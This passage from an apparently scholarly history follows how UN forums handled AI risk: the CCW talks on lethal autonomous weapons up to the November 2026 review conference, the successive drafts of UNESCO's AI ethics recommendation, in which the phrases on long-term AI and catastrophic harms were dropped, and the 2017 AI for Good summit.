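Angela Kane, who led the UN's disarmament work until 2015, said at Davos in January 2016 that the world had been slow to act on autonomous weapons, according to *Stop killer robots before it is too late, scientists tell Davos forum* (Sailhan, 2016).

The second letter appeared on 21 August 2017, the day the cancelled session should have started. The Australian researcher Toby Walsh organised it, and its 116 signatories were founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman. They addressed the CCW directly, warning of wars fought on a larger scale than ever and faster than people can follow, and of misuse by despots, terrorists and hackers. They asked the delegates to find a way to protect everyone from these dangers, a vaguer request than the call for a ban that many newspapers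 reported.

When the group did meet, in November 2017, campaigners showed delegates *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film that Russell and the Future of Life Institute had released that week. In the film, swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to hunt down political opponents who match a list of criteria, and Russell says at the end that the component technologies already exist. It passed two million views on YouTube. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped write American policy on autonomous weapons, replied in a magazine article that armies would find ways to stop such drones and that no government was mass-producing them to kill civilians. He granted that a terrorist might build a crude version. His reply was a reasonable answer to the scale of the attacks in the film, but less so to its basic idea, because small armed drones have since become one of the main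 weapons of the war in Ukraine. People still steer most of those drones.

These interventions ran together several warnings that need different remedies.

The worry about losing human judgement concerns individual attacks, in which a machine picks the target and nobody weighs whether that person should die. Requiring a human decision for each attack deals with this, but it does little against cheap mass killing, because a dictator who wants a massacre will approve every target. For mass killing, the sensible comparison is with chemical weapons, where states ban production and stockpiles.

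Each government may prefer a world without lethal autonomous weapons and still build them in case the others do. To avoid an arms race, governments would need a way to check on each other, which is hard when a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only by a software update.

Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict without anyone intending it. The New Atlantis writer compared this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems interacting at high speed cut the Dow Jones index by almost a tenth before it recovered. Two armies' systems might trigger each other in the same way, but there would be no recovery from a "flash war" between nuclear powers. In response to a question from China, ICRAC (2015) told the meeting that autonomous weapons would raise the risk of pre-emptive attacks "up to and including nuclear weapons". Scharre, who also took the danger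 seriously, pointed out that states would keep their algorithms secret from each other, so neither side could predict how the systems would interact. He proposed agreed "rules of the road" and "firebreaks". The ICRAC member objected that negotiating safety rules for such weapons might amount to legalising them.

Of these four claims, the one about escalation came closest to describing a global catastrophe. Russell's remark about controllability was a fifth claim, and the only one about a problem to be solved through computer science.

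### Meaningful human control

The talks centred on a phrase from Article 36, "meaningful human control". In its opening statement on 13 May 2014, recorded in *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, the organisation suggested that delegates focus on the need for such control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude cases in which a person is technically involved but has no real say, such as an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Heyns had described the same problem with supervisors, who may have the power to override a robot but lack the time and information to do so because the robot decides in nanoseconds.

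In a later paper, Article 36 set out what control would require. The technology must be predictable, reliable and open to inspection. The user must have accurate information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings. Somebody must exercise judgement at the right moment and be able to intervene, and somebody must be accountable afterwards.

In "meaningful human control", "control" means a commander's control over an attack, while in Bostrom's control problem it means the makers' control over a system more intelligent than they are. The two meanings are close, since a system that nobody can predict or stop would fail Article 36's test. A treaty using the phrase could therefore have addressed Russell's concern without mentioning superintelligence. But such a treaty would cover only weapons, and states never agreed on the phrase. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human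 judgment", the wording of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which leaves more room to decide what is appropriate.

### The eleven guiding principles

The group's main achievement before 2022 was a list of eleven guiding principles. It had drafted ten by the end of 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019) records that states endorsed the list that November. In short form:

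- (a) International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, LAWS included.
- (b) Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines.
- (c) Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that the use of these weapons is lawful.
- (d) States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command.
- (e) States must check whether international law would forbid a new weapon.
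- (f) Developers should consider physical security, hacking, terrorists and proliferation.
- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation belong in the design, testing and deployment of any weapon.
- (h) States should consider how the technology could help them to comply with the law.
- (i) Policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology, that is, treat it as if it were human.
- (j) Discussions and policies should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of "intelligent autonomous technologies".
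- (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue, because it balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes reviewed each principle and found little that was new. No state had ever denied that the laws of war apply to these weapons. Checking new weapons was already a treaty obligation. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, traces this obligation to article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the campaign group takes its name. The principle about terrorists and hackers could apply to any weapon. Moyes attributes the principle on helping states comply with the law chiefly to the United States, which argues that smarter weapons can spare civilians. He thought it flattered armies by implying that they already obey the law. He viewed the principle on human-machine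 interaction more favourably, but regarded it as a placeholder for work that states had yet to do.

Set against the researchers' warnings, the list is very uneven.

| Warning | Place in the 2019 principles |
|---|---|
| Loss of human judgement | Prominent, as responsibility, accountability and "human-machine interaction" |
| Cheap mass killing | Slight, as a risk that terrorists acquire the weapons |
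| Arms race | None, apart from the word "proliferation" |
| Accidental escalation | None, apart from a general line on risk assessment |
| AI beyond human control | None |

The laws of war explain most of this pattern. They govern the conduct of particular attacks: who may be targeted, how much harm to civilians is lawful and which commander is responsible. Concerns about human judgement fit easily into those terms. Accidental wars do not, and neither do arms races, in which no single step need break the law. According to the chair's summary in GGE on LAWS (2019), the group's work was "throughout, rooted in IHL language and concepts", which allowed a precise discussion. It did, but the discussion left out whatever could not be expressed in those terms.

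Moyes thought the principle against anthropomorphising was probably a useful reminder, because people on both sides kept saying that a machine would "struggle" to apply the rule of proportionality, under which an attack must not cause excessive harm to civilians. That rule binds commanders, not machines. He mentions no dispute about runaway AI in connection with the principle, although it looks at first like a way to silence talk of uncontrollable AI.

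Taken literally, the principle against anthropomorphism is consistent with Bostrom's argument, which also warns against anthropomorphism. The paperclip maximiser feels no hatred or ambition, and it is dangerous because it lacks human motives. A well-briefed delegate could have made the case without breaching the principle, but it would have been awkward in practice. A sentence such as "the system will try to avoid being switched off" sounds like anthropomorphism to anyone who has not read the argument, so a delegation that wanted to change the subject could easily have objected.

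The principle on peaceful uses is more harmful. Moyes thought the anxiety behind it "wildly out of step with reality", since the ban on blinding lasers had not affected civilian lasers. He allowed that some countries might more reasonably worry that richer states would use arms control as a pretext for denying them technology. His criticism holds for weapons, but for extinction risk the principle is counterproductive, because the systems that Bostrom feared would probably come from civilian laboratories, and any serious remedy might slow those laboratories down. Delegates who accepted the principle had promised not to interfere with the most likely source of that danger, although the promise applies only within the CCW, which had no authority over civilian AI research.

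Moyes noted that the loose wording on risk assessment could cover sources of unpredictability inside a system and harms that the laws of war do not recognise. This might have brought catastrophic AI risk into the talks, but nobody seems to have pursued it for advanced AI.

The list of principles came too late to have shut out the extinction framing, because the narrowing of the talks was already complete. Heyns had set strong AI aside in 2013, and the CCW's first mandate tied the talks to the treaty's own purposes. The United States narrowed the subject further in April 2016, when its delegation insisted in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) that the talks concerned future weapons, and so excluded drones with remote pilots, homing torpedoes and missile defences such as Patriot. The delegation also remarked that some others seemed to treat LAWS as "synonymous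 with artificial intelligence", meaning machines capable of self-learning. That left a rather narrow subject, weapons that did not exist yet but were not too futuristic either.

### How a few states set the limits

Positions hardly moved between 2014 and 2022, so under the consensus rule the drafts shrank to fit the same few objections.

The United States argued that existing law was enough and that autonomy could make attacks more accurate. It accepted voluntary good practices but opposed a treaty. Russia was the most resistant, denying that the weapons needed any new rules and often contesting procedure. India had an interest in the group's success because it had chaired the group in its first two years, but it considered a binding instrument premature and wanted the talks to stay in the CCW.

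In a working paper of April 2018, China defined lethal autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings so as to expand their abilities beyond human expectations. China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Critics replied that the definition was so narrow that the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want. They had a point, since a commander has little use for a weapon that cannot be switched off.

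China's description of a machine that nobody can stop and that exceeds its makers' expectations is closer to the extinction framing than anything else a government submitted in writing to these talks. It may be left over from China's interest in superintelligence in 2015, or it may simply have been a way to support a ban without giving anything up. The other delegations treated it as a question of definition and did not pursue the idea further.

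The opposing states wanted a ban. Stop Killer Robots (2015) named Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan, and by 2020 Human Rights Watch counted thirty. Most were unlikely to build such weapons but might face them. France and Germany proposed a political declaration as a compromise, and in 2019 they presented the eleven principles as one through their Alliance for Multilateralism, without changing the substance.

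In June 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, impatient with the talks, told the group to negotiate a new protocol. It asked what it could mean to "operationalize" guiding principles, or to discuss best practices for weapons that supposedly did not exist (Stop Killer Robots, 2019).

The campaigners also had to fight for meeting time. States allotted the group seven days for 2019 and ten for 2020. The treaty was short of money because some parties were behind with their payments, and according to Article 36's *Struggling for meaning at the CCW*, delegates spent much of the November 2019 meeting on finances. States at that meeting asked the group to work on the "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework", which each state could interpret as it liked. The principles then became the basis of the group's work in 2020, according to SIPRI,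 so delegates spent another year discussing a text they had already agreed.

In 2021 the group held three sessions and considered four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, clearer guidance on existing law, or no new legal measures. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that it could not agree on a recommendation or on how to describe its deliberations. At the sixth review conference in December, most of the states that spoke wanted to begin negotiating rules. The United States, Russia and India were among those that did not, and the conference agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022. The short report from those talks noted the various proposals and repeated that the laws of war apply, but did not choose between the proposals.

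### Did weapons crowd out extinction?

By the end of 2022, governments had spent nine years on LAWS and had no negotiated text on AI as an extinction risk. One explanation is that diplomats associated "dangerous AI" with killer robots, and that the few researchers who could have pressed them on extinction risk used up their credibility on weapons instead.

The Future of Life Institute worried about both autonomous weapons and the loss of control over AI, and it raised the issue of weapons in Geneva. Russell did the same. *What if* (Russell, 2015), a post accompanying a World Economic Forum session on what happens if machine intelligence escapes its makers, begins with lethal autonomous weapons. A busy official could understandably have taken the two subjects for one. The 2015 letter's concern for the reputation of AI research suggests a further motive for focusing on weapons, since researchers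 can support a ban on them without casting doubt on their own work.

The first half of the theory, that another framing crowded out the extinction framing, is much weaker. Extinction was never competing for the CCW's time. The weapons talks began in 2013, before *Superintelligence* came out, and without them the delegates would have spent those days on incendiary weapons and explosives in cities, which were already competing for the agenda. Warnings about arms races and accidental wars also dropped out of the principles, although both are clearly weapons problems. The focus on the laws of war excluded them, and it would have excluded extinction even without a film about drones.

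Defenders of the talks can go further and argue that the weapons framing helped. It led to the only standing UN forum on AI and the use of force, gave Russell an audience of 90 states, and prompted China's remark about superintelligence. It also established that accountability cannot pass to a machine, which is a better starting point for a rule on advanced AI than anything the crime or development framings produced. The talks trained people too, including Gill, who became the Secretary-General's envoy on technology in 2022.

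Autonomous weapons are also linked in substance to catastrophic AI risk, as Russell argued in 2015, because an AI system with bad goals can do more harm if it already commands weapons. Keeping people in charge of force removes one route to catastrophe, but a forum restricted to weapons cannot discuss others, such as persuasion, hacking or engineered disease.

The talks probably took some of its advocates' time away from the extinction framing, but very little of the diplomats' attention. The forum's main weakness is that its founders designed it so that one government can block it. Adding a more speculative danger to its agenda would have required the agreement of states that would not accept rules on autonomous weapons.

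### The November 2026 review conference

The stalemate eased a little after 2022. In 2023 states asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025) repeats this mandate. In December 2023 the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with India and Russia among the four. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report, but its resolution could not start a negotiation in Geneva.

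The drafting was slow. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Its provisional definition covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates preparing for the review conference (transcript in United Nations, 2026).

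The seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign's count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The treaty has 128 parties. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

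*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the last days of the talks, and the sequence illustrates how the consensus rule works. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", which nobody could define, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

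The group therefore has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president defended this as a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Tegmark objected that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" while the weapons were already enabling atrocities.

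Some supporters of a treaty now want to leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in the 1990s. That would free them from the veto, but the countries that build most of the weapons would probably stay away.

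## UNESCO's ethics recommendation, draft by draft

At the request of its member states, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) drafted a worldwide standard on the ethics of AI. For a little under four months in 2020, the draft called for research on the risks of "long-term AI" in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". The version that member states adopted in November 2021 contained neither phrase.

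Warnings about advanced AI faded from the Geneva talks, with little record of how that happened. UNESCO's drafts are public and have numbered paragraphs, so anyone can see when the wording changed and who was in charge of the text at the time.

### A study that opened with Hawking

UNESCO takes advice from the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a group of independent experts that has discussed new technologies since its first session in 1999. On 11 September 2018 one of its members, the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, led a UNESCO round table on AI. UN News (2018) came close to describing AI as an extinction risk when it introduced the event. It mentioned fears of "an existential threat to humanity itself", and legislators and technologists who worried that general AI could become superintelligent "at an exponential rate, escaping human control".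 The article did not name these people, and the round table's guests may not have agreed with them.

COMEST's *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2019, opens by citing Hawking's fear that AI could be an "existential threat" and then notes that no AI is yet a general-purpose agent. This was correct, but it does not answer Hawking, who was warning about machines that nobody had built. Heyns had similarly set strong AI aside in his 2013 report, which led to the Geneva talks. COMEST and Heyns both had good reasons to concentrate on existing technology, and in both cases the diplomats who came later also started from existing technology.

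Verbeek explained the study's approach at a UN forum on the information society in 2019. According to the *Session 195 transcript* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the moderator gave each panellist two minutes and a choice of three questions, including one about AI's immediate and long-term ethical challenges. Verbeek began by calling AI "a technology of the mind" that changes how people think, understand the world and make choices, and added that UNESCO is "all about the life of the mind".

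This is a good description of AI, and it makes AI look like a natural subject for UNESCO. It also affects which dangers seem relevant. If AI is a technology of the mind, the obvious worries are manipulation, bias and the loss of languages and cultures. Human extinction would end the life of the mind too, but few people would think to include it among these worries.

### Twenty-four possible principles

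In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, which includes all member states, asked the director-general to prepare a recommendation on AI ethics. A UNESCO recommendation is a set of principles that states adopt together but do not have to ratify. Governments decide how to apply it and report on their progress, usually every four years. UNESCO therefore had a mandate to address AI in terms of ethics and rights two years before states agreed on the text.

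UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 independent experts from all regions of the world in March 2020. UNESCO's staff prepared a working document for them, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (10 April 2020). The staff told the experts that they could decide what went into the draft, but that governments would negotiate the final text.

The working document is mostly tables of examples. Its third annex lists 24 possible principles, with short summaries of how other organisations had worded each one. None deals with long-term AI, AGI or catastrophe. The closest is a remark under human rights, from COMEST's 2017 report on robots, that people should not confuse robots with humans even if a robot has a "learning capacity that exceeds individual human cognition". The remark is about dignity belonging to humans and does not cover what such a robot might do.

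The twelve principles in COMEST's own study, listed in the first half of the table, do not include safety. COMEST does ask for "human control at all times" in the study, and the staff added a note that control could sometimes do harm. On war and peace, COMEST wanted AI that would "never operate out of human control". These phrases sound like Bostrom's control problem, but they are demands, and Bostrom's question was whether anyone would know how to meet them.

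The experts had stronger material in the working document's reading list. It includes the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, in which the Future of Life Institute called for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", and OpenAI's 2018 charter, which is about building AGI safely. The staff used neither in the table. They relied mainly on texts from the UN, the Council of Europe, the OECD and similar bodies, and on two academic surveys that compared dozens of existing sets of principles.

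In one of those surveys, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found the theme of fairness in every document it examined, privacy and accountability in 97 per cent, and safety and security in 81 per cent. Counting themes is a sensible way to show negotiators what people already agree on, but a poor way to find a serious danger that only a few authors mention.

UNESCO's staff did not always follow the majority. They made the environment one of three foundational values because it "receives little attention or is overlooked" in existing principles. They called it "the existential necessity" for humanity to enjoy the benefits of AI, which is how the word "existential" came into the drafts. Other principles also neglected extinction risk, but the staff did not make the same argument for it. The environment had support from the Paris Agreement and a 2017 UNESCO declaration on climate ethics.

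UNESCO had some basis in its own texts for addressing extinction risk. In 1997 it had adopted the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations, which has an article on the perpetuation of humankind. The experts cited the declaration in the preamble of their drafts. It gave UNESCO no authority over AI companies, but it would have been a reasonable reply to anyone who argued that human survival was outside UNESCO's remit.

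### Paragraph 40

Because of the pandemic, the experts met online, working from the end of March to the beginning of May 2020. Their draft, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), is dated 15 May and has twelve principles, including one on safety and security. Paragraph 40 gives governments the leading role in keeping AI safe, through national and international standards. The draft then calls for continuous support for strategic research on the risks of "different approaches to realize long-term AI", in order to avoid "catastrophic harms".

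The draft did not define "long-term AI". The term probably means AGI, since the words "approaches to realize" suggest something that does not exist yet and could be built in several ways. "Catastrophic" need not mean extinction. Even so, this was the furthest the extinction framing got at UNESCO, and it had reached the second stage of the scale, "written".

The sentence was also unusually practical. Paragraph 40 turned Bostrom's 2015 request for a research field into a call for governments to fund research, which they do routinely. They could do so without believing that catastrophe was likely or slowing anything down.

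No public document names the person who proposed the sentence. The obvious candidate is Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the 24 experts. Zeng had led work on the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several universities and institutes published in May 2019. Their "Long-term Planning" section encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of AGI and superintelligence and recommends "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. Paragraph 40 closely resembles this section, also combining "strategic", "continuously" and "potential" risks. Zeng later founded a Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, which also fits the unusual term.

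In their preamble, the experts also cited an older set of principles by Zeng, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018. UNESCO's staff had put these on the reading list but left out the better-known Beijing principles.

This evidence is circumstantial. The word "catastrophic" appears in the Asilomar principles but not in the Beijing principles, and any of the other 23 experts could have taken it from Asilomar. Several people may also have written the sentence together. But if Zeng did propose it, there is a parallel with Geneva, where China submitted the government working paper that came closest to the extinction framing. Both cases would then count against the view that extinction risk is a preoccupation of Oxford and Silicon Valley.

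### The summer of 2020

UNESCO then invited comments from around the world. More than 800 responses came in through an online form. Over 500 people took part in regional meetings, which UNESCO organised with host countries, and about 500 more attended workshops run by partner organisations. Other UN agencies contributed joint input. UNESCO counted more than 50,000 comments on the text, nearly thirty per participant, so many must have been small changes of wording.

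The experts had a few weeks in August and early September to revise the draft in response to 50,000 comments. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, is much longer than the May text. The experts also reorganised it into four values, ten principles and ten areas of policy.

The experts moved paragraph 40 from the principles to the policy area on governance, where it became paragraph 64. They kept the leading role of governments and added multilateral organisations. They also kept the research, in firmer wording that makes member states responsible for supporting it. But the research is now on the "potential safety and security risks of AI technologies", and the terms "long-term AI" and "catastrophic harms" are gone. The sentence also encourages research into transparency and explainability, and suggests additional funding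 for it.

The word "existential" appears once in the September draft, in paragraph 17, where it describes the environment.

The experts also changed what they said about the distant future. In May, they had written that AI could one day challenge humans' special sense of experience and consciousness, "but this is not yet the case". In September, they kept the prediction but replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and dropped the final clause. The long-term worry left in the text was therefore how people will see themselves when machines can do what only humans used to do.

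No public record appears to explain the deletion. UNESCO's cover note to the September draft gives the number of comments but not the reasons for individual changes. Someone may have objected to the phrases, or an editor may have removed an undefined term while moving the paragraph. The published drafts are equally consistent with both explanations.

They do show that the two phrases disappeared while the expert group that had written them was still working on the text, before governments began negotiating it. Governments had no formal veto at this stage, unlike in Geneva, but they could take part in the consultation, and UNESCO's plan allowed them to observe the experts' meeting, so informal pressure is possible.

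### Governments take over

UNESCO sent the draft to its member states in September 2020, and 48 of them had commented by the end of the year. In January and February 2021, the secretariat incorporated their comments into a new version with an eleventh policy area. About 300 people representing 102 member states then negotiated online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, took part only as an observer because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018.

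UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) is a fairly frank account of the negotiations. Because the April session got through only a small part of the text, the Kuwaiti chairperson, Adam Al Mulla, held more than forty hours of informal consultations over twelve days between the two sessions. States submitted over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs, and paragraph 64 was among those under discussion.

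The report by the rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, records many disagreements. Russia objected to the term "gender diversity". Iran wanted the text to condemn unilateral coercive measures, meaning sanctions. Singapore worried that sharing code and datasets would compromise privacy and cybersecurity. Several governments feared that ethics might replace human rights law. The report does not mention long-term AI, catastrophic harm or a dispute over paragraph 64.

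Under the chairperson's rules, states could reopen only amendments that they had submitted on time, so a government that wanted to restore the May 2020 wording would have had to request it by the end of May 2021. There is no sign that any did. The majority might also have objected that the subject was outside UNESCO's remit, as it did with sanctions, which it regarded as a matter of international law and security. It also rejected extra references to "peace, security and stability", saying the text already covered them.

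An unfamiliar idea could still survive the drafting. Paragraph 23 describes each person as part of a larger whole, which loses something whenever other people do. The United Kingdom asked where this came from, and the report's answer cites three scholars of Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. The passage had been in the draft since May 2020, and it stayed. The idea of "catastrophic harms" was hardly stranger, but by then the draft no longer included it, so there was no passage to defend.

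UNESCO moved the list of other organisations' principles from the preamble to an annex of its report because states wanted to avoid long lists. The annex includes most of these principles, including those of the Partnership on AI and the Montreal Declaration, but omits Zeng's Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which both 2020 drafts had cited. The report does not explain this omission either.

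UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. In paragraph 64, the Recommendation asks companies as well as states to support research on the "potential safety and security risks of AI technologies".

| Text | Who controlled it | Wording on advanced AI and catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| COMEST study, February 2019 | UNESCO's advisory commission | Hawking's "existential threat" in the opening, then a note that no AI is yet a general-purpose agent |
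| Working document, 10 April 2020 | UNESCO staff | None among 24 possible principles; "existential" describes the environment (paragraph 34) |
| First version, 15 May 2020 | 24 appointed experts | Research on the risks of "long-term AI", "to avoid catastrophic harms" (paragraph 40) |
| First draft, 7 September 2020 | The same experts, after the consultation | Research on the risks of "AI technologies" (paragraph 64); "existential" describes the environment (paragraph 17) |
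| Negotiations, April to June 2021 | Governments | No recorded dispute over paragraph 64 |
| Adopted text, 23 November 2021 | UNESCO's General Conference | As in September 2020, with companies added (paragraph 64) |

### What grew instead

While paragraph 40 was losing its two phrases, the rest of the text expanded a great deal, most clearly on ethical impact assessment. The staff had suggested such assessments in April 2020 as a way to predict harm before anyone uses a system. The May draft included an "impact assessment" goal, but the actions under it mostly concerned jobs, monopolies, culture and the environment. By September, ethical impact assessment was the first policy area. UNESCO's experts wanted governments to adopt a regulatory framework for the assessments, with outside review and public results. They also wanted public authorities to ask first whether they should use AI at all.

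The May draft had no section on gender. The September draft had six paragraphs on it, which call for dedicated public funds and for support to women who start AI businesses. Culture and the environment, which had shared a heading, became separate policy areas. A new area on health and social well-being covers addiction, companion robots, chatbots and the effects of AI on children. Few people had a companion robot in 2020, so the experts were evidently considering future harms as well as existing ones.

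The drafts also recommended that governments raise public awareness of anthropomorphism, including in the language used about AI. This resembles the Geneva principle against treating weapons as human, but the main concern here was children and robots.

The May principles did not mention life and death decisions. The September draft required "final human determination" for them. In the adopted text, states extended this requirement to decisions whose effects are "irreversible or difficult to reverse", and added that people should not, as a rule, cede life and death decisions to AI systems. The delegates in Geneva had been arguing over a similar rule for weapons since 2014 without agreeing on its terms.

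The adopted text also bans the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The ban is not in the September draft, so it was added in the secretariat's revision or the negotiations. The rapporteur's report does not mention any argument over it, which is surprising because some of the states that accepted the ban run very large surveillance systems.

It probably helped that the text was voluntary, since governments can agree to a great deal when nothing is binding. Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis" in the preamble, and the other states agreed. Those states then resisted attempts to weaken later passages, arguing that nothing in the document was binding anyway. Any commitment to research on catastrophic harms would also have been voluntary.

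Under the recommendation, UNESCO's staff must develop one method for impact assessments and another for measuring how ready each country is to apply the text. The ethics framing therefore reached the last stage of the scale, with an agreed text and staff who had a continuing reason to care about it.

### Do these safeguards cover long-term safety?

Supporters of the recommendation can argue that it lost very little of value in the summer of 2020. The term "AI technologies" covers "long-term AI", so a government that wants to fund research on the control problem can still cite paragraph 64. That paragraph also includes a call for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", which any serious regulation of advanced AI would need.

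Several other provisions would be useful against a dangerous AI system, whether or not they were written for that purpose. States should not give AI systems legal personality, which would make it harder for a system to own property or sign contracts in its own name. They should also protect whistle-blowers and prevent monopolies in AI. Bostrom's greatest fear was a single project far ahead of all the others. The experts described ethics as a basis on which societies can "accept or reject" AI technologies, which leaves rejection as an option. The adopted text requires a human decision when an outcome would be irreversible, and an existential catastrophe is the clearest case of that.

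There is also a political argument for starting with existing systems. Officials who have learned to assess a welfare algorithm, and have refused to buy one, will find it easier to refuse a more dangerous system. If UNESCO had started with superintelligence, it might never have got 193 states to agree on anything.

The counterargument is that these rules protect people from the misuse of systems that their owners control, while extinction risk concerns losing that control. Suppose a company is training a model that can do AI research by itself. The recommendation applies, because its definition of an AI system's life cycle begins with research. An impact assessment along UNESCO's lines would look for effects on human rights, vulnerable groups, workers and the environment. The assessors might find biased data and high electricity use, but nothing on that list would prompt them to ask whether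 the model could resist being switched off.

The passages on human oversight have a similar gap. They are mainly about responsibility, and require that it always be possible to attribute an AI system's actions to a person or an organisation. That is a good rule for a hospital or a court, where someone can pay compensation and correct the mistake, but it is of no use after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to hold responsible. The experts also wrote that people may rely on AI in limited contexts, provided that the decision to cede control is theirs. In Bostrom's argument, people do make that decision but cannot reverse it. The April working document mentioned an "off switch", quoting COMEST's 2017 report, but the September draft does not.

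Even the principle on safety has a different focus. In UNESCO's May version, its only paragraph besides paragraph 40 was a sentence about avoiding unintended harm and vulnerability to attack. By September the experts had added that safety would be achieved through "sustainable, privacy-protective data access frameworks" that lead to better training on good data. Better data reduces errors and bias, but it does little about a capable system with the wrong goal, which would only pursue that goal more competently.

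The second view is stronger on the central question. The safeguards would help where people are still in charge of AI and are deciding how much to hand over to it, which describes most decisions about AI. They would do little for the technical problem of making a very capable system do what its makers want. Only the research in paragraph 64 could address that problem, and a ministry can comply with that paragraph by funding a study of data leaks. Without the two deleted phrases, a researcher seeking money to work on the problem has to persuade the ministry that this is the kind of safety research UNESCO meant.

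## Development programmes and intergovernmental AI principles

While UNESCO's experts and member states worked on a single text, the rest of the UN system started hundreds of AI projects, and groups of mostly rich countries agreed on short lists of principles. Nearly all of the projects were framed as development work in support of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The principles focused more on growth and trust.

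### The first AI for Good summit

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) held its first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva from 7 to 9 June 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs prize competitions for inventors. About 500 people attended. According to the ITU's official report, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), the aim was to speed up AI solutions to problems such as poverty, hunger and ill health. The speakers included the heads of the World Health Organization and Amnesty International, executives from Audi and Microsoft, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Fei-Fei Li and Stuart Russell.

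None of the summit's twelve plenaries and sixteen working groups was on long-term safety. ITU's full list covers hunger, education, smart cities, the future of work and similar subjects. The closest was a working group on privacy and security, which UNICRI led with two other UN bodies and Irakli Beridze moderated. In the programme, ITU noted that AI-powered technologies "can self-advance", a capability central to Bostrom's argument, but its concern was that this made it unclear how to apply the usual principles of data protection.

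Russell raised the subject anyway in a plenary on the first afternoon, comparing the builders of AI to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish. He said intelligent machines will be "incredibly good at carrying out what we ask them to ...", and that people have a long history of asking for the wrong thing. De Geyter (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an account of the session for the news service Intellectual Property Watch, adds that Russell thought it "ridiculous" to say that people can turn the machines off. The Geneva weapons talks had assumed that people could, following Christof Heyns.

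Russell's warning was one of several. On the same stage, UNICRI's director called AI a weapon, and a co-founder of UNICEF's innovation unit predicted a "devastating effect" on jobs, especially in poor regions. ITU's official report has fourteen pages on the promise of AI and its applications and two on its perils, including one paragraph on the King Midas analogy. The only direct reference to the end of humanity is in the chapter on ethics, which includes a remark by the computer scientist Joseph Konstan that autonomous weapons could annihilate humanity "in a matter of minutes". The report also records a disagreement about whether humans would still have a role in the future, adding in brackets "not necessarily, according to some participants!" The chapter on next steps mentions neither point and is mostly about regulation, technical standards and cooperation between disciplines.

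Some of the researchers gave the audience reasons not to worry yet. Bengio said that human-level AI was still very far away, and the psychologist Gary Marcus thought that progress towards "true AI" had stalled. Such views were common in 2017. Bengio later changed his mind and became one of the most prominent scientists to warn that AI could cause human extinction.

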